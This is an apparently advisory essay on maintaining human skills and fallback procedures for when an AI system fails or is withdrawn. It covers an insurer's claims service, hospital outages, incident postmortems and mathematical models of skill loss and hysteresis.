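| Method | At the insurer | Advantage | Weakness |
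|---|---|---|---|
| Practice quota | Everyone decides about five claims a week without AI | Keeps many people in practice | May be too little to maintain speed |
| Rotation | Everyone works without AI one week in ten | Exercises the whole job under normal pressure | Slower service, and nine weeks between turns |
| Specialist reserve | Ten people always work without AI | Preserves the most skill and provides trainers | Too few people to run the service |
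| AI that keeps the user working | The model gives hints, or answers only after the reader has decided | Provides practice on every claim | Takes longer, and people may stop trying |

Nobody has established how large a practice quota should be. Park and colleagues calculate that doing 20 per cent of tasks without AI preserves 92 per cent more skill than their baseline, but the figure comes from a mathematical model rather than a trial. Five claims a week is only 5 per cent of what a reader would handle without AI, so the insurer should increase the quota if test scores fall.

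A specialist reserve works well for rare and difficult tasks, but ten people can handle only 200 claims a day. If everyone else had lost the skill, the queue would reach its limit in under six days.

The evidence is best for AI that keeps its user doing the work. Examples include Bastani's tutoring version and chess computers, which replace the opponent and leave the player to think. Yao cites research finding that training with chess computers raised players' ratings by about 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players. In an advertising experiment, experts produced worse ads when a model drafted them, while non-experts improved when it commented on their own drafts.

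A reader who knows the answer will appear in a moment may guess instead of thinking, so the insurer would still need the tests. It could use this design for refusals and large payments, set a quota for everyone, and have a few specialists handle the hardest claims.

### When practice makes the service worse

If AI improves a service, people who practise without it may harm their customers or patients. In the Norwegian trial, the less experienced doctors found a polyp in 39.5 per cent of examinations with AI and 31.9 per cent before they had it. If AI caused the whole difference, 100 practice examinations by these doctors would leave about eight patients with a polyp that AI would have helped to find. AI made no measurable difference for the experienced doctors, so their patients would probably lose little.

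Too little practice without AI can harm patients, but so can the practice itself. Suppose 50 practice examinations a year would protect a doctor from losing 6 points of detection, the fall Budzyń and colleagues found. If the practice harms patients as much as in the Norwegian example, about four of the 50 patients will go home with an undetected polyp. The practice then prevents more harm than it causes only if the doctor does more than 63 other examinations a year without AI. Practice is therefore easier to justify where AI is often unavailable than where it almost never fails.

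The insurer can avoid most of this conflict by having readers decide first and compare their answers with the model's before anyone writes to the customer. The customer waits a little longer but benefits from both answers. Doctors can practise detection on recorded examinations with known results, though they can't learn to handle the camera this way.

When people have to practise on real patients without such a check, an experienced colleague should supervise, and patients should know and be able to refuse. Hospitals should share the practice fairly, so that patients at the poorest clinic don't bear the risk for everyone else.

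### Which skills to give up

Programmers surveyed for *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) read documentation less when they use AI, and learn fewer new programming languages or learn them less thoroughly. This may be sensible, since they can spend the time designing software and directing AI. Shen and Tamkin expect remembering the exact syntax of commands to matter less. An organisation that tried to preserve every skill would lose much of what it gains from AI.

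A skill is worth preserving if the answer to all three of these questions is yes:

- Would someone need it to run the fallback, or to notice that the AI is wrong?
- Would it take longer to hire or retrain people than the service can wait?
- Would losing it cost more in an average year than keeping it?

Typing in policy numbers fails the second question because the insurer could hire typists within days. Recognising suspicious water-damage claims passes the first two questions.

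The insurer can answer the third question with the expected-loss rule. Testing 49 people for four days a year costs about £23,500 at the contractors' price of £120 a day, and the practice costs nothing extra because the audits take place anyway. Losing both providers' models for 60 working days would cost £1.6 million with capable readers and £3 million without them. If the chance of that happening is 2 per cent a year, the readers' skills are worth £28,000 a year, slightly more than the tests cost.

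If the chance of a withdrawal were 1 per cent, the readers would be worth only £14,000 as protection against it. The insurer might still keep them, because they also catch the model's mistakes every week and because it has promised to decide the claims of injured and homeless customers within two working days. Before giving up any skill, the insurer should ask the last people who have it to write down how they do the work, and should keep some of their old cases for training.

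## Operating when the AI fails

The insurer's quarterly tests show whether each reader can still decide claims alone. The insurer also needs to know whether 40 readers can keep the claims service running when the model stops at a busy time and nobody is sure who is in charge. It has to decide beforehand how far the service may shrink, what triggers each reduction and who can order it, and then practise working that way.

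### Levels of service

| Level | What the insurer does | Time to start | Claims a day | Fails when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another model | Moves to the second provider's tested model | 5 working days | 2,000 | Both providers are down, or both models make the same error |
| Older model | Returns to the version it used before the last update | 1 hour | 2,000 | The provider is down or has withdrawn access |
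| Fixed rules | Lets simple software pay small claims that meet written conditions | Same day | 500 | A claim needs judgement |
| Manual work | Has its readers decide urgent claims first | Same day | 800 | Urgent claims exceed what the readers can handle |
| Orderly stop | Records and acknowledges claims but decides none | Minutes | 0 | The stop lasts longer than customers can wait |

The insurer can combine these levels. During the five days it takes to move to another provider, the rules and the readers can together handle 1,300 claims a day. The queue would then grow by 700 a day and reach the limit of 10,000 in 14 working days, compared with eight if the readers worked alone. The rules can't process letters, though, so customers would have to type the cause and amount of the loss into a form, which the insurer has to build in advance.

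When the insurer can't trust any of its methods, for example because someone has corrupted the customer register, an orderly stop is better than carrying on. During the stop, staff still record when each claim arrived, tell customers when they will hear more, and finish or cancel payments already under way.

To choose its minimum service, the insurer should identify the customers who would suffer lasting harm within days without help, and check that it could help all of them on a bad day. Normally, perhaps 100 of the 2,000 daily claims come from people who are injured or homeless. After a storm, 1,500 of 5,000 claims might come from people who can't live in their homes, nearly twice as many as the readers can decide in a day. The minimum service then has to be less than a full decision on each claim. If a reader can approve a hotel and emergency repairs in a ten-minute call, 40 readers can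 make 1,920 calls in an eight-hour day, and the rest of each claim can wait.

A list of urgent cases can easily leave people out. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 59 studies and found two groups at particular risk. The first is people having a stroke or a cardiac arrest, who can never wait. The second is people with conditions such as cancer or diabetes, who may be stable but depend on digital systems for treatment and can get worse quickly without them. The insurer might have customers like the second group, such as a family whose rent it pays every month while builders repair their house. The family wouldn't appear in the queue because they have no new claim.

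The more harm a mistaken change would do, the more senior the person ordering it should be. Returning to the older version unnecessarily wastes about an hour, so any shift supervisor should be able to order it without asking the team that runs the model. An orderly stop delays 2,000 claims a day, so only the head of claims or a named deputy, one of whom is always on call, should be able to order it. *Digital Specimen Tracking- and ISO 15189-Oriented Risk Management in Anatomic Pathology*, a study of Austrian laboratories, likewise calls for explicit responsibility for "go/no-go" decisions. Resuming use of the AI should require more evidence than stopping it, because by then everyone will want to clear the queue.

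### Triggers

Software can detect an outage by counting failed requests and alert the supervisor if, for example, more than 5 per cent fail for five minutes. Notice of a withdrawal may arrive by email on a Friday evening, as it did for Fable 5 in June 2026, so whoever reads the provider's messages out of hours must know how to start the fallback.

Silent degradation is harder to detect because every request appears to succeed. Shelby recommends regularly testing the system on cases with known answers. Suppose the insurer mixes 200 old claims into each day's work, with the right sums already agreed by experienced readers, and returns to the older version if the model misreads seven or more. At the usual error rate of 1 per cent, this would cause a false alarm about once a year. The faulty update raises the rate to 4 per cent, so the test would have a 69 per cent chance of detecting it on the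 first day and a 97 per cent chance within three days. In three days the update would cause about 180 additional errors, well below the limit of 600. The tests would add a tenth to the model bill but take almost none of the readers' time.

The insurer has to set the threshold in advance, because a manager with a growing queue can easily find a reason to dismiss seven errors. It should also switch away from the AI before investigating, since one false alarm a year does little harm if switching back takes an hour.

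Known-answer claims can't reveal problems with kinds of claim they don't include, so the insurer should also monitor the model's inputs and outputs, such as the share of photographs, the average payment and the number of claims sent to investigators. If that number falls from 30 a day to 10, either the claims or the model has changed. Staff can run the known-answer claims to help tell which. If the model still gets those right, the incoming claims have probably changed, and readers should check a sample because the model may be wrong about the new ones.

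### How Anthropic missed its own faults

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how three faults made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. The first began on 5 August and sent about 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer texts. A routine change on 29 August to how Anthropic spread work across its servers increased that share, which reached 16 per cent in the worst hour of 31 August. The second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third, in a program that prepares Claude to run on Google's chips, sometimes made the model discard the most likely next word.

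Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish their reports from the usual complaints and didn't open an investigation until late in the month. Its tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read. *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on Anthropic's status page, reported on 12 September that the company had found the causes and deployed mitigations. Anthropic published the full explanation on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault appeared.

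The insurer's own tests might have done better, but only once the fault had grown. Suppose half the misrouted claims had come back with a wrong sum. At first the error rate would have risen from 1 to 1.4 per cent, or from 2 errors in 200 to about 3, a change the daily test would almost never detect. But that is only eight extra errors a day, so the insurer would have had 75 working days before reaching its limit of 600. Adding up the results over a month would help, because 56 errors where 40 were expected starts to look suspicious. In the worst hour, the test would have found 18 errors in 200.

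Averages also hid how badly some users fared, because once a request went to the wrong server, follow-up requests tended to go there too. If an insurer sent its test claims through a separate account, they could all pass while its real claims went to the wrong servers, so test and real claims need to take the same route.

Misrouting peaked at 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud. The fault lay in how Anthropic ran the model, so a customer who could have switched to the same model on Amazon would have avoided nearly all of the misrouting.

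Quality declined again in spring 2026, this time in the coding tool Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the decline to three changes: a lower default for how long the model thinks, a bug that kept deleting its earlier reasoning, and an instruction to keep answers short. Neither Anthropic's staff nor its tests reproduced the problems at first. Broader tests later showed that the instruction had lowered scores on one test by 3 per cent. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* that the company had initially implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. A customer with months of its own test results could have disputed this more easily.

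These faults didn't affect the model that customers call directly from their own software, so a test of that model would have missed them. To catch such faults, a deployer has to test the product its staff use, with the settings they use. LiveNerf, a public tracker, runs the same 78 questions on Claude Opus 5.5 every day, but with a fixed effort setting, so it wouldn't detect a change to the default.

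### How long the queue lasts

Suppose a benefits office receives 1,000 applications every working day. Each of its 30 staff can decide 40 a day with AI or 10 by hand, so the office can decide 1,200 a day with AI and 300 without it. If it loses the AI for 18 working days, the queue grows by 700 a day and reaches 12,600. Once the AI returns, the office can decide only 200 more applications a day than it receives, so clearing the queue takes another 63 working days.

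If *a* cases arrive each day, staff can handle *h* by hand and *c* with AI, and the loss lasts *L* days, the recovery takes

*L*(*a* − *h*) / (*c* − *a*) days.

Here, each day without AI adds three and a half days of recovery because capacity (*c*) is only slightly higher than demand (*a*). An office that had cut its staff until the two were equal would never clear the queue.

Suppose the office can hire 20 temporary staff who work as fast as the permanent ones.

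| When the extra staff work | Waiting when the AI returns | Further days to clear the queue |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 12,600 | 63 |
| During the loss only | 9,000 | 45 |
| After the AI returns only | 12,600 | 13 |
| Throughout | 9,000 | 9 |

Extra staff help most after the AI returns, because each can then decide 40 applications a day instead of 10. Managers may be tempted to send them home then. The office also needs them while the AI is unavailable if it can't tolerate more than 10,000 waiting applications, because without them the backlog would pass that limit on the fifteenth day.

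Sorting applications by urgency changes who waits, though the queue stays the same length. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 daily applications come from people who can't afford food or heating. If staff work in order of arrival, 2,520 of these urgent applications are waiting when the AI is working again, and someone who applied that day will wait another ten working days. If staff take urgent applications first, they can decide all 200 on the day they arrive and still have time for 100 others.

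Sorting also takes staff time. If it displaces 40 decisions a day, the queue ends up 720 applications longer and recovery takes nearly four more days. Staff will also misjudge some cases. An urgent application in the wrong pile could wait about three weeks, so applicants need a way to report that their situation is or has become urgent.

### Hospitals working on paper

There is little published evidence of what happens when an organisation loses an important AI system, but hospitals have often had to work without their electronic records. They lost access because of technical faults or ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's computers and demand payment.

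*Hacked to Pieces* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) studied ransomware attacks on American hospitals. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), the number of patients fell by 17 to 24 per cent in the first week and recovered within three weeks. Among patients already in hospital when the attack began, in-hospital deaths rose by 34 to 38 per cent. If 3 in 100 such patients would normally have died, that is about one more death per 100. The study compared these hospitals with others that were attacked at least five weeks later, which is fairer than comparing them with hospitals that were never attacked.

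Losing one AI tool should do much less harm than losing every computer. But in any organisation, as in these hospitals, the people in most danger may be those it is already looking after. The insurer should therefore look first for claims that the model had only partly processed when it stopped.

To find them, it needs a list outside the failed system. In November 2017, three Swedish emergency departments lost their record system for 96 hours, about half of it planned. Wretborn, Ekelund and Wilhelms (2019), in *Emergency Department Workload and Crowding During a Major Electronic Health Record Breakdown*, compared how they coped:

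| Department | Backup list of patients | Extra staff | Change in median stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional trauma centre | Shared digital list | A full team | 19 minutes longer |
| Community hospital | None | One doctor in the daytime | 76 minutes longer |
| Small rural hospital | Whiteboard | One doctor to sort patients in the daytime | No significant change |

The whiteboard may have helped the rural hospital less than it appears to in the table, because staff could see most of their small department anyway. Still, a list takes so little work that the insurer hardly needs stronger evidence to keep one. It could export every open claim's number, urgency and status each night to a file that ordinary software can read.

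The Swedish breakdown happened because the servers couldn't handle a new version of the record system. Clinical staff had suggested a full-scale test beforehand, but managers turned it down, mainly for lack of resources.

Hillel Yaffe, an Israeli hospital with 546 beds, lost access to all its computers in a cyberattack in October 2021. Staff didn't know which patients were on their wards. *When all computers shut down* (Abbou, Kessel and colleagues, 2024) describes how the hospital first reduced demand for its services. Ambulances took patients with mild and moderate injuries elsewhere, surgeons postponed operations that weren't urgent, and laboratories ran only critical tests. Senior doctors decided who needed tests or a bed. Over the following weeks, the hospital performed an average of 143 operations a week, compared with 243 in the same period of 2019, while births and heart catheterisations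 did not fall much.

The insurer could copy most of this by putting its most experienced readers at the front of the process and asking customers with small claims to wait. But it might not be able to send customers elsewhere. The hospitals near Hillel Yaffe still had their computers, whereas if a provider withdraws a model that the whole industry uses, every insurer loses it on the same day.

Ordinary performance targets can also cause trouble in an emergency. *What are the implications for patient safety and experience* describes an IT breakdown at an English hospital during which patients waited six to eight hours for blood results. A member of staff said some went to wards unnecessarily because their results hadn't arrived within the four-hour target for emergency patients. The insurer should suspend its usual speed targets when it enters degraded mode, or staff may decide easy claims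 first to meet them.

### Air France 447

Pilots sometimes have to take over from automation without warning. On 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic on autopilot when ice blocked its speed sensors. The autopilot disconnected while the captain was resting, and two copilots had to fly by hand. One of them wrongly pulled the nose up (Occupational Health & Safety, *AF447 Report Triggers Alarm Bells*, 2011). The aircraft climbed from 35,000 to 38,000 feet, stalled and fell into the sea, killing all 228 people on board.

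The copilots noticed the failure, and one said they had lost the speeds. But neither called for the written procedure for unreliable speed readings, and neither had trained for it at high altitude. FlightGlobal reports that the French investigators attributed the pilot's excessive inputs to "the startle effect and the emotional shock", made worse by a lack of training. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* quotes their finding that confusion and the breakdown of teamwork "fed on each other" in the first minute.

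The insurer has hours to respond, while the pilots had only minutes, so it should use some of that time to get organized. When an alarm sounds, the supervisor could pause all payments for 15 minutes, read the first page of the procedure aloud and give each person a job. A hospital that uses AI to watch patients' vital signs couldn't pause, so its staff would need training much closer to a pilot's.

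The fault that disconnected the autopilot also left the copilots without reliable speed readings. A faulty scanner could cause the insurer a similar problem, because the readers who took over from the model would get the same bad scans. They need a way to see the original documents.

### Real and fake fallbacks

A proposal for chemical plants treats a fallback as real if the organisation could run for 72 hours without AI, under stress, this week. The fallback needs specific triggers, and staff must know who can switch the AI off. They must also have practised the change while senior managers watched them keep the service within its limits. A plan that says staff will "switch to manual" fails the test if nobody has tried it.

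Being able to shut down a chemical plant safely doesn't mean that staff can run it without AI. Emergency shutdown systems work independently of the AI and can make a unit safe in seconds, so managers may wrongly conclude that they are protected if the AI fails. After years of AI recommendations, operators may not remember the normal settings. The proposal illustrates this with an imagined exercise in which staff expect to regain control within 30 minutes but take much longer. It has no measurements from a real plant.

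I think 72 hours is a good starting point but a poor standard for everyone. An intensive care unit may fail within minutes, while the insurer would pass the test easily and could still get into trouble in the second week. Each organisation should base the length of the test on the time it would need to switch to something else, which for the insurer is five to seven working days.

### A drill for the insurer

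**Scope.** The insurer assigns a quarter of its claims, 500 a day, to ten readers chosen at random. These readers work without any tool that runs on provider A's models, including the fraud score and the letter-writing chatbot. The other claims go through the AI as usual.

The drill lasts five working days, the same length as the planned switch. The readers should decide 200 claims a day, so 1,500 will be waiting at the end. That is below 2,500, a quarter of the insurer's limit. The ten readers' time costs £6,000 at the contractors' price, and customers with minor claims wait several days longer.

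Staff know the date of the first drill so that they can learn the procedure. For later drills, they know only the month. Each of these begins with wrong answers planted among the results of known-answer tests, so that somebody has to notice them. Where a surprise drill could injure someone, as in a hospital, staff should practise in a simulator instead.

**Measures and pass marks.** The insurer fixes these beforehand:

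| Measure | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Time from the alarm to the order to switch | 30 minutes |
| Time from the order to the first manual decision | 2 hours |
| Speed on the last three days | 20 claims per reader per day |
| Wrong sums among the 1,000 claims decided | No more than 20 |
| Urgent claims undecided after two working days | None |
| Claims missing or paid twice after the return | None |

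To save time, the insurer can count wrong sums by running the 1,000 claims through the AI afterwards and having someone examine every disagreement. It also needs to check a random sample of the claims where the results agree, in case both are wrong.

**Safe abort.** The drill ends immediately if an urgent claim has waited a full working day, if the queue passes 2,000 or if a real emergency occurs. Anyone taking part can ask to stop, and one named person outside the drill decides. The AI stays ready throughout, and somebody must check beforehand that the team can return to it within minutes. A drill that stops early counts as failed, but nobody should be punished for stopping it, or people will carry on when they should stop.

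When the AI returns to service, it first processes the claims that the readers have already decided, without issuing any payments. If its answers are acceptable, it can start on the queue. This order matters even more after a real failure, because the provider may have changed the model while repairing it.

Staff then reconcile the two sets of records. Copying is a common source of error. When a critical-care unit in London unexpectedly lost its record system, staff moved prescriptions to paper charts. Mehta, Sloss and colleagues compared the charts with the original prescriptions for 47 patients in *A review of prescribing & administration errors* (2019). They found 26 medication errors and a missing allergy, although pharmacists had double-checked some of the charts.

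At the insurer, the worst mistake would be paying a claim by hand and then letting the AI pay it again. If staff forgot to mark 2 per cent of the 1,000 manual decisions, 20 customers could receive two payments. Staff therefore need to record the claim number, the time and the reader's name for every manual decision. The AI shouldn't start on the queue until someone has matched these records with the bank's list of payments.

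### How drills mislead

The insurer picks readers for the drill by lot because confident people are more likely to volunteer, so a drill with volunteers would probably make the fallback look too good. Suppose the volunteers decide 24 claims a day and the average reader decides 16. The insurer would expect 960 decisions a day from its 40 readers but get 640, and the queue would reach its limit after a little over seven days instead of nearly ten.

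Short drills also make the fallback look better than it is. *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* describes a planned interruption at a hospital with 1,936 inpatients. It began at 2 a.m. and lasted about 90 minutes, and staff had warning. They issued 22 prescriptions through the emergency system, each taking 19 minutes on average to complete. This was a sensible time to upgrade the servers, but a drill at that hour would have shown little about how the fallback would work on a busy Monday. It also wouldn't have included a shift change or tired staff.

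The tools that staff use as backup can contain hidden AI. The readers may search policy documents with software that relies on an embedding model, or their spreadsheet may have an assistant that fills in missing values. Contractors who come to help may paste letters into a chatbot. Asking people to avoid AI isn't enough, because many won't know when they are using it. During the drill, the insurer should block all connections from the readers' computers to AI providers, ask its software vendors what AI they run on their own servers, and record everything that stops working. If the scanners no longer produce readable text, for example, the insurer has found another dependence to add to its map.

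## When a population that relies on AI can go back to working without it

The insurer can order its readers to work without AI for a week, but nobody can give that order to a whole profession, whose members decide for themselves and watch how their colleagues are doing. For example, nearly all of the independent loss adjusters whom insurers hire to inspect damaged buildings might come to let AI write their reports. If the AI then became expensive or unreliable, the adjusters might go back to writing reports themselves, or they might have lost too much skill to try.

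Three mathematical models of AI dependence from 2026 share a feedback loop: people who use AI lose skill, and people with less skill have more reason to use AI. A population can therefore stay dependent after its original reason for using AI is gone. This is hysteresis, in which the state of a system depends on its history as well as on present conditions.

### How Lambiotte's model works

In Lambiotte's model, published in November 2026, each person works either with AI or without it. Work done without AI is worth *s*, the person's own skill, which ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 is a full expert. Work done with AI is worth *b*, whatever the person's skill. If *b* is 0.4, AI-assisted work is worth 40 per cent of an expert's unassisted work.

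An adjuster's skill moves towards 1 when they work without AI and towards 0 when they use it. In Lambiotte's standard case, if one unit of the model's time is a week, the gap between the adjuster's skill and the value it is moving towards shrinks by about 18 per cent each week in either direction.

About once a week, each adjuster looks at a randomly chosen colleague. If the colleague works the other way, the adjuster copies them with probability

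½ + 0.4 × (colleague's earnings − own earnings)

An AI user who earns 0.4 and meets an unaided colleague who earns 0.9 therefore switches 70 per cent of the time. Adjusters see what others earn, not what they themselves would earn after switching, so one who has lost all skill may copy the successful colleague and then earn nothing at first.

The ratio ρ (the Greek letter rho) compares how fast skills adapt with how often people change their behaviour. If skills adapt at rate λ and people reconsider at rate *r*, then

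ρ = 2λ / *r*

ρ includes a factor of 2 because people copy a colleague who works the other way only about half the time. With λ at 0.2 a week and *r* at once a week, ρ is 0.4. When ρ is small, people switch back and forth before their skills change much. When it is large, they stay with one way of working long enough to become experts or to forget nearly everything.

### Why returning is harder than starting

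When everyone in a profession is an expert, everyone earns 1. An adjuster who tries AI earns *b*, so AI spreads only if *b* is above 1. How fast skills change doesn't matter, because her colleagues are all still experts.

Suppose everyone uses AI and has no skill left. An adjuster who stops using it, whom Lambiotte calls a holdout, earns nothing at first but improves the longer she works without it. Nearly every colleague she meets uses AI, so she may soon give up, and anyone who copies her also starts with no skill. The profession returns to unaided work only if each holdout wins over more than one other person, on average, before giving up. Lambiotte shows that this happens when the holdouts' average skill, over the time they hold out, is greater than *b*. The threshold of return, θ*, is the value of *b* at which the two are equal.

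This threshold is easy to work out under weak selection, when earnings have almost no influence on whom people copy. Let *m* be the holdouts' average skill. Practice raises it by λ(1 − *m*) a week. Holdouts give up at rate *r*/2, and unskilled beginners take their place, which lowers the average by (*r*/2)*m* a week. The two effects balance when

θ* = *m* = ρ / (1 + ρ)

For ρ = 0.4, the threshold is 0.29. When earnings matter as much as in the copying rule above, the least skilled holdouts give up first, so the remaining ones are more skilled on average and the threshold rises to 0.32. Lambiotte checked this by placing 20 holdouts among 10,000 simulated AI users. Their chance of winning over the population fell to zero as *b* rose from 0.30 to 0.34.

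If *b* lies between θ* and 1, a population keeps working the way it already does, whether as experts or with AI. Suppose the adjusters adopted AI when it was worth more than expert work, and a price rise has since cut *b* to 0.4. They would earn two and a half times as much if they were all experts again, but 0.4 is above the threshold θ* of 0.32, so they stay with AI. By Lambiotte's formulas, the holdouts' average skill is only 0.30 and each wins over about 0.85 others. A group of 20 holdouts therefore shrinks to 17, then to about 15, and eventually disappears.

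If the adjusters relearned twice as fast, the threshold would rise to 0.49. The holdouts' average skill would be 0.51, each would win over about 1.2 others, and the profession would go back to working without AI.

This example assumes that people change only by copying someone. If they instead chose at random 2 per cent of the time, both states would be stable only when *b* was between 0.48 and 0.82. When *b* was 0.4, the adjusters would go back to unaided work even without faster relearning. A profession in which a few people keep trying to work without AI is therefore much less likely to get stuck. But random choices also make experts adopt AI sooner, when *b* reaches 0.82 instead of 1.

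### Forgetting, and who still has the skill

The speed of forgetting doesn't affect the threshold of return, because a holdout who has lost all their skills starts from zero however long the loss took. But faster forgetting makes it easier for a mixed population to become fully dependent. At *b* = 0.6, the tipping point is 59 per cent of people using AI in the standard case, 71 per cent if skills fade half as fast, and 48 per cent if they fade twice as fast.

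Knowing how many people use AI and how skilled they are on average isn't enough to predict what will happen. Imagine 100 adjusters, of whom 70 use AI, and suppose that 60 of the 100 are experts and the rest have no skill. With *b* at 0.6, the outcome depends on where the experts are:

| Experts among the 30 non-users | Experts among the 70 AI users | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | Everyone returns to unaided work |
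| 10 | 50 | Everyone ends up using AI |

AI users compare their earnings with those of colleagues who work without AI, so the skill of those colleagues matters most for whether the population can go back. An expert who uses AI earns the same as a novice who uses it, and her skill fades until she stops using it. In this case, Lambiotte finds that skill held by a non-user counts about three times as much as skill held by an AI user. A professional body that tested its members would therefore need to report results for users and non-users separately.

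A temporary advantage can also have a lasting effect. Lambiotte started with a population that mostly worked without AI at *b* = 0.6, temporarily raised *b* to 1.2, as a period of low prices might, and then restored it. When the increase lasted 15 time units, all 20 simulated populations went back to unaided work. When it lasted 16 units, 30 per cent stayed with AI, and when it lasted 17, they all did. If people reconsider once a week, 16 units is about four months. The critical duration was about 37 units when skills faded at a quarter of the standard speed, and 11 when they faded four times as fast as the standard.

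The four-month figure is an illustration, and is probably too short to be a forecast. At the standard rate of skill loss, an AI user would lose 91 per cent of her skill in 12 weeks. The Polish doctors' detection rate fell by about a fifth over a similar period, though they still did some examinations without AI. Lambiotte didn't fit the model to data, and in the model everyone is equally able to learn and equally likely to meet anyone else.

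### Park and colleagues' threshold

Park and colleagues made stronger claims in March 2026. Their model tracks two averages, human capability *H* and delegation *D*, the share of tasks that people hand to AI:

d*H*/d*t* = α(*H* + ε)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − β*HD*

d*D*/d*t* = γ(*K* − *H*)(1 − *D*)*D* + δ*D*²(1 − *D*)

In the equation for *H*, people learn at rate α from the tasks they still do, and learn faster if they already have some skill. They forget at rate β as they delegate. The small number ε lets someone with no skill learn slowly. In the equation for *D*, people delegate more when the AI's ability *K* exceeds their own, with strength γ, and when others delegate, with strength δ.

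Park and colleagues simulated 100 people and found that capability stayed above 0.8 when *K* was below 0.8, but ended at 0.59 when *K* was 0.85 and at 0.16 when it was 0.90. They concluded that skill collapses at a threshold near *K* = 0.85. They estimated *K* for GPT-4 by comparing AI and human scores on four tests, and found that it had already reached 0.86 in March 2023. A lower estimate of GPT-4's bar exam result would put it at 0.83, below the threshold.

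In the equations, a fully skilled population that doesn't delegate is stable for every *K* below 1, so there is no threshold at 0.85. The simulated people began with a capability of about 0.8 and already delegated a tenth of their tasks. When Park and colleagues started the equations at a capability of 0.95 with 2 per cent delegation, capability stayed near 1 for every *K* below 1. They attribute the simulation's lower threshold to random fluctuations that push people into dependence, but the starting point probably matters too.

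The calibration is also weak. Park and colleagues estimated how fast people forget in each of four fields from a single observation, and a model with one adjustable rate can always match one number. For aviation, they treated the pilots' 38 per cent failure rate, mentioned earlier, as a 38 per cent loss of skill over 20 years. If each pilot who failed had lost a fifth of their skill and the others none, the average loss would be 7.6 per cent and the forgetting rate about a sixth of the paper's estimate.

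Park and colleagues' largest test compared their model with school mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, using time online as a proxy for delegation. With three adjustable numbers, the model accounted for 95 per cent of the variation. But pupils who go online may be watching films or studying, and the tests took place before ChatGPT existed. The researchers also supplied internet use as an input instead of having the model predict it, so they tested only the equation for *H*, while the collapse depends on both equations. They call the threshold a hypothesis and acknowledge that the evidence doesn't establish it.

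Their recommendation that people do 20 per cent of tasks without AI needs similar caution. At *K* = 0.9, this much practice raised final capability from 0.159 to 0.305, the 92 per cent improvement mentioned earlier. But people started at about 0.8, so they still lost more than half their skill. It took 40 per cent practice to keep final capability above 0.5, the level Park and colleagues treat as resilient.

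### Experts and dependents

Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, developed a model similar to Lambiotte's, though the two projects were independent. In both models, AI-assisted work can lose value as more people use AI, because their work becomes alike, though Lambiotte's results above leave this effect out. Frigerio and colleagues also assume that AI users never fall below a minimum skill η (eta). The average gap in skill between people who work without AI and those who use it is then

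(1 − η) × ρ / (1 + ρ)

With no minimum skill and 40 per cent of people using AI, average skill is 0.6 whatever ρ is. At ρ = 0.03, the gap is 0.03 and nearly everyone's skill is close to 0.6. At ρ = 3, the gap is 0.75, and most people are either near-experts or almost helpless without AI. This split begins to appear when ρ is around 1.

When some people in a population work without AI and others depend on it, the population can more easily return to working without it, because the unaided workers stay skilled and others can see that they do well. But many people would still be unable to work if the AI failed. An insurer that hired adjusters from a profession divided this way could check their average score and still send someone who couldn't write a report without AI.

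Frigerio and colleagues also found that more varied AI output can make dependence harder to reverse. If every AI-written report sounds the same, an adjuster who writes her own stands out. More varied AI output reduces this advantage. In one of their examples, it meant that the benefit of using AI had to fall to 0.65, rather than 0.79, before users went back to unaided work. The benefit at which people adopted AI hardly changed. They don't recommend making AI more repetitive, since variety may be valuable for other reasons.

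### Where the models disagree on policy

Lambiotte suggests training people who go back to unaided work, because faster relearning raises the threshold of return. In his model, tools that keep users thinking slow forgetting but only delay lock-in. According to Frigerio and colleagues, however, such tools can make a return easier and even prevent lock-in.

The difference comes from how years of AI use affect a person's skill. In Lambiotte's model, she eventually loses all of it, however slowly. In Frigerio and colleagues' model, a tool that keeps her practising can raise the minimum she retains. Without the loss of value from similar work, their formulas put the weak-selection threshold of return at (ρ + η) / (1 + ρ), where η is the minimum skill. With ρ at 0.4, raising η from 0 to 0.3 raises the threshold from 0.29 to 0.50, so the adjusters at *b* = 0.4 would return. Which policy is better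 therefore depends on whether a tool preserves part of the skill permanently or only slows its loss.

In Frigerio and colleagues' model, switching often between working with and without AI keeps skills more equal but leaves the population more prone to lock-in. Park and colleagues would have everyone regularly practise working without AI. An organisation that needs all its staff in an emergency has reason to do this, but a profession that mainly needs people to see that unaided work is still worthwhile might do better with a group who always work without AI.

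The models differ most on how quickly people recover after losing all their skill. In Lambiotte's standard case, an adjuster with no skill who practises without interruption is halfway back to expert in about three and a half weeks. Park and colleagues assume that people with little skill learn very slowly, and suggest that a society that delegated for a decade might need centuries to recover. They give about 2,000 time units for a return to half capability, but their own equation gives about 92, because learning speeds up as skill returns. Losing half under full delegation takes about 23. Lambiotte's assumption seems better suited to an adjuster who is out of practice, and Park and colleagues' to a profession that has also lost its teachers and manuals.

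All of this concerns people who can choose whether to use AI. When a provider withdraws a model, the insurer's readers have to stop using it, and the main question is how quickly they can relearn the work.

There is good evidence that unused skills fade, but little evidence that populations have two stable states. *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (Krakauer, 2026) cites a review of 53 studies in which people's performance fell by about 1.4 standard deviations after a year without practice. Krakauer's model of a single user also has two stable states, one competent and one dependent, but he grades the evidence for them as moderate and indirect. He proposes giving the same people more access to a tool and then less. If they recover their skill only at a much lower level of access than the one at which they lost it, that would be evidence of hysteresis.

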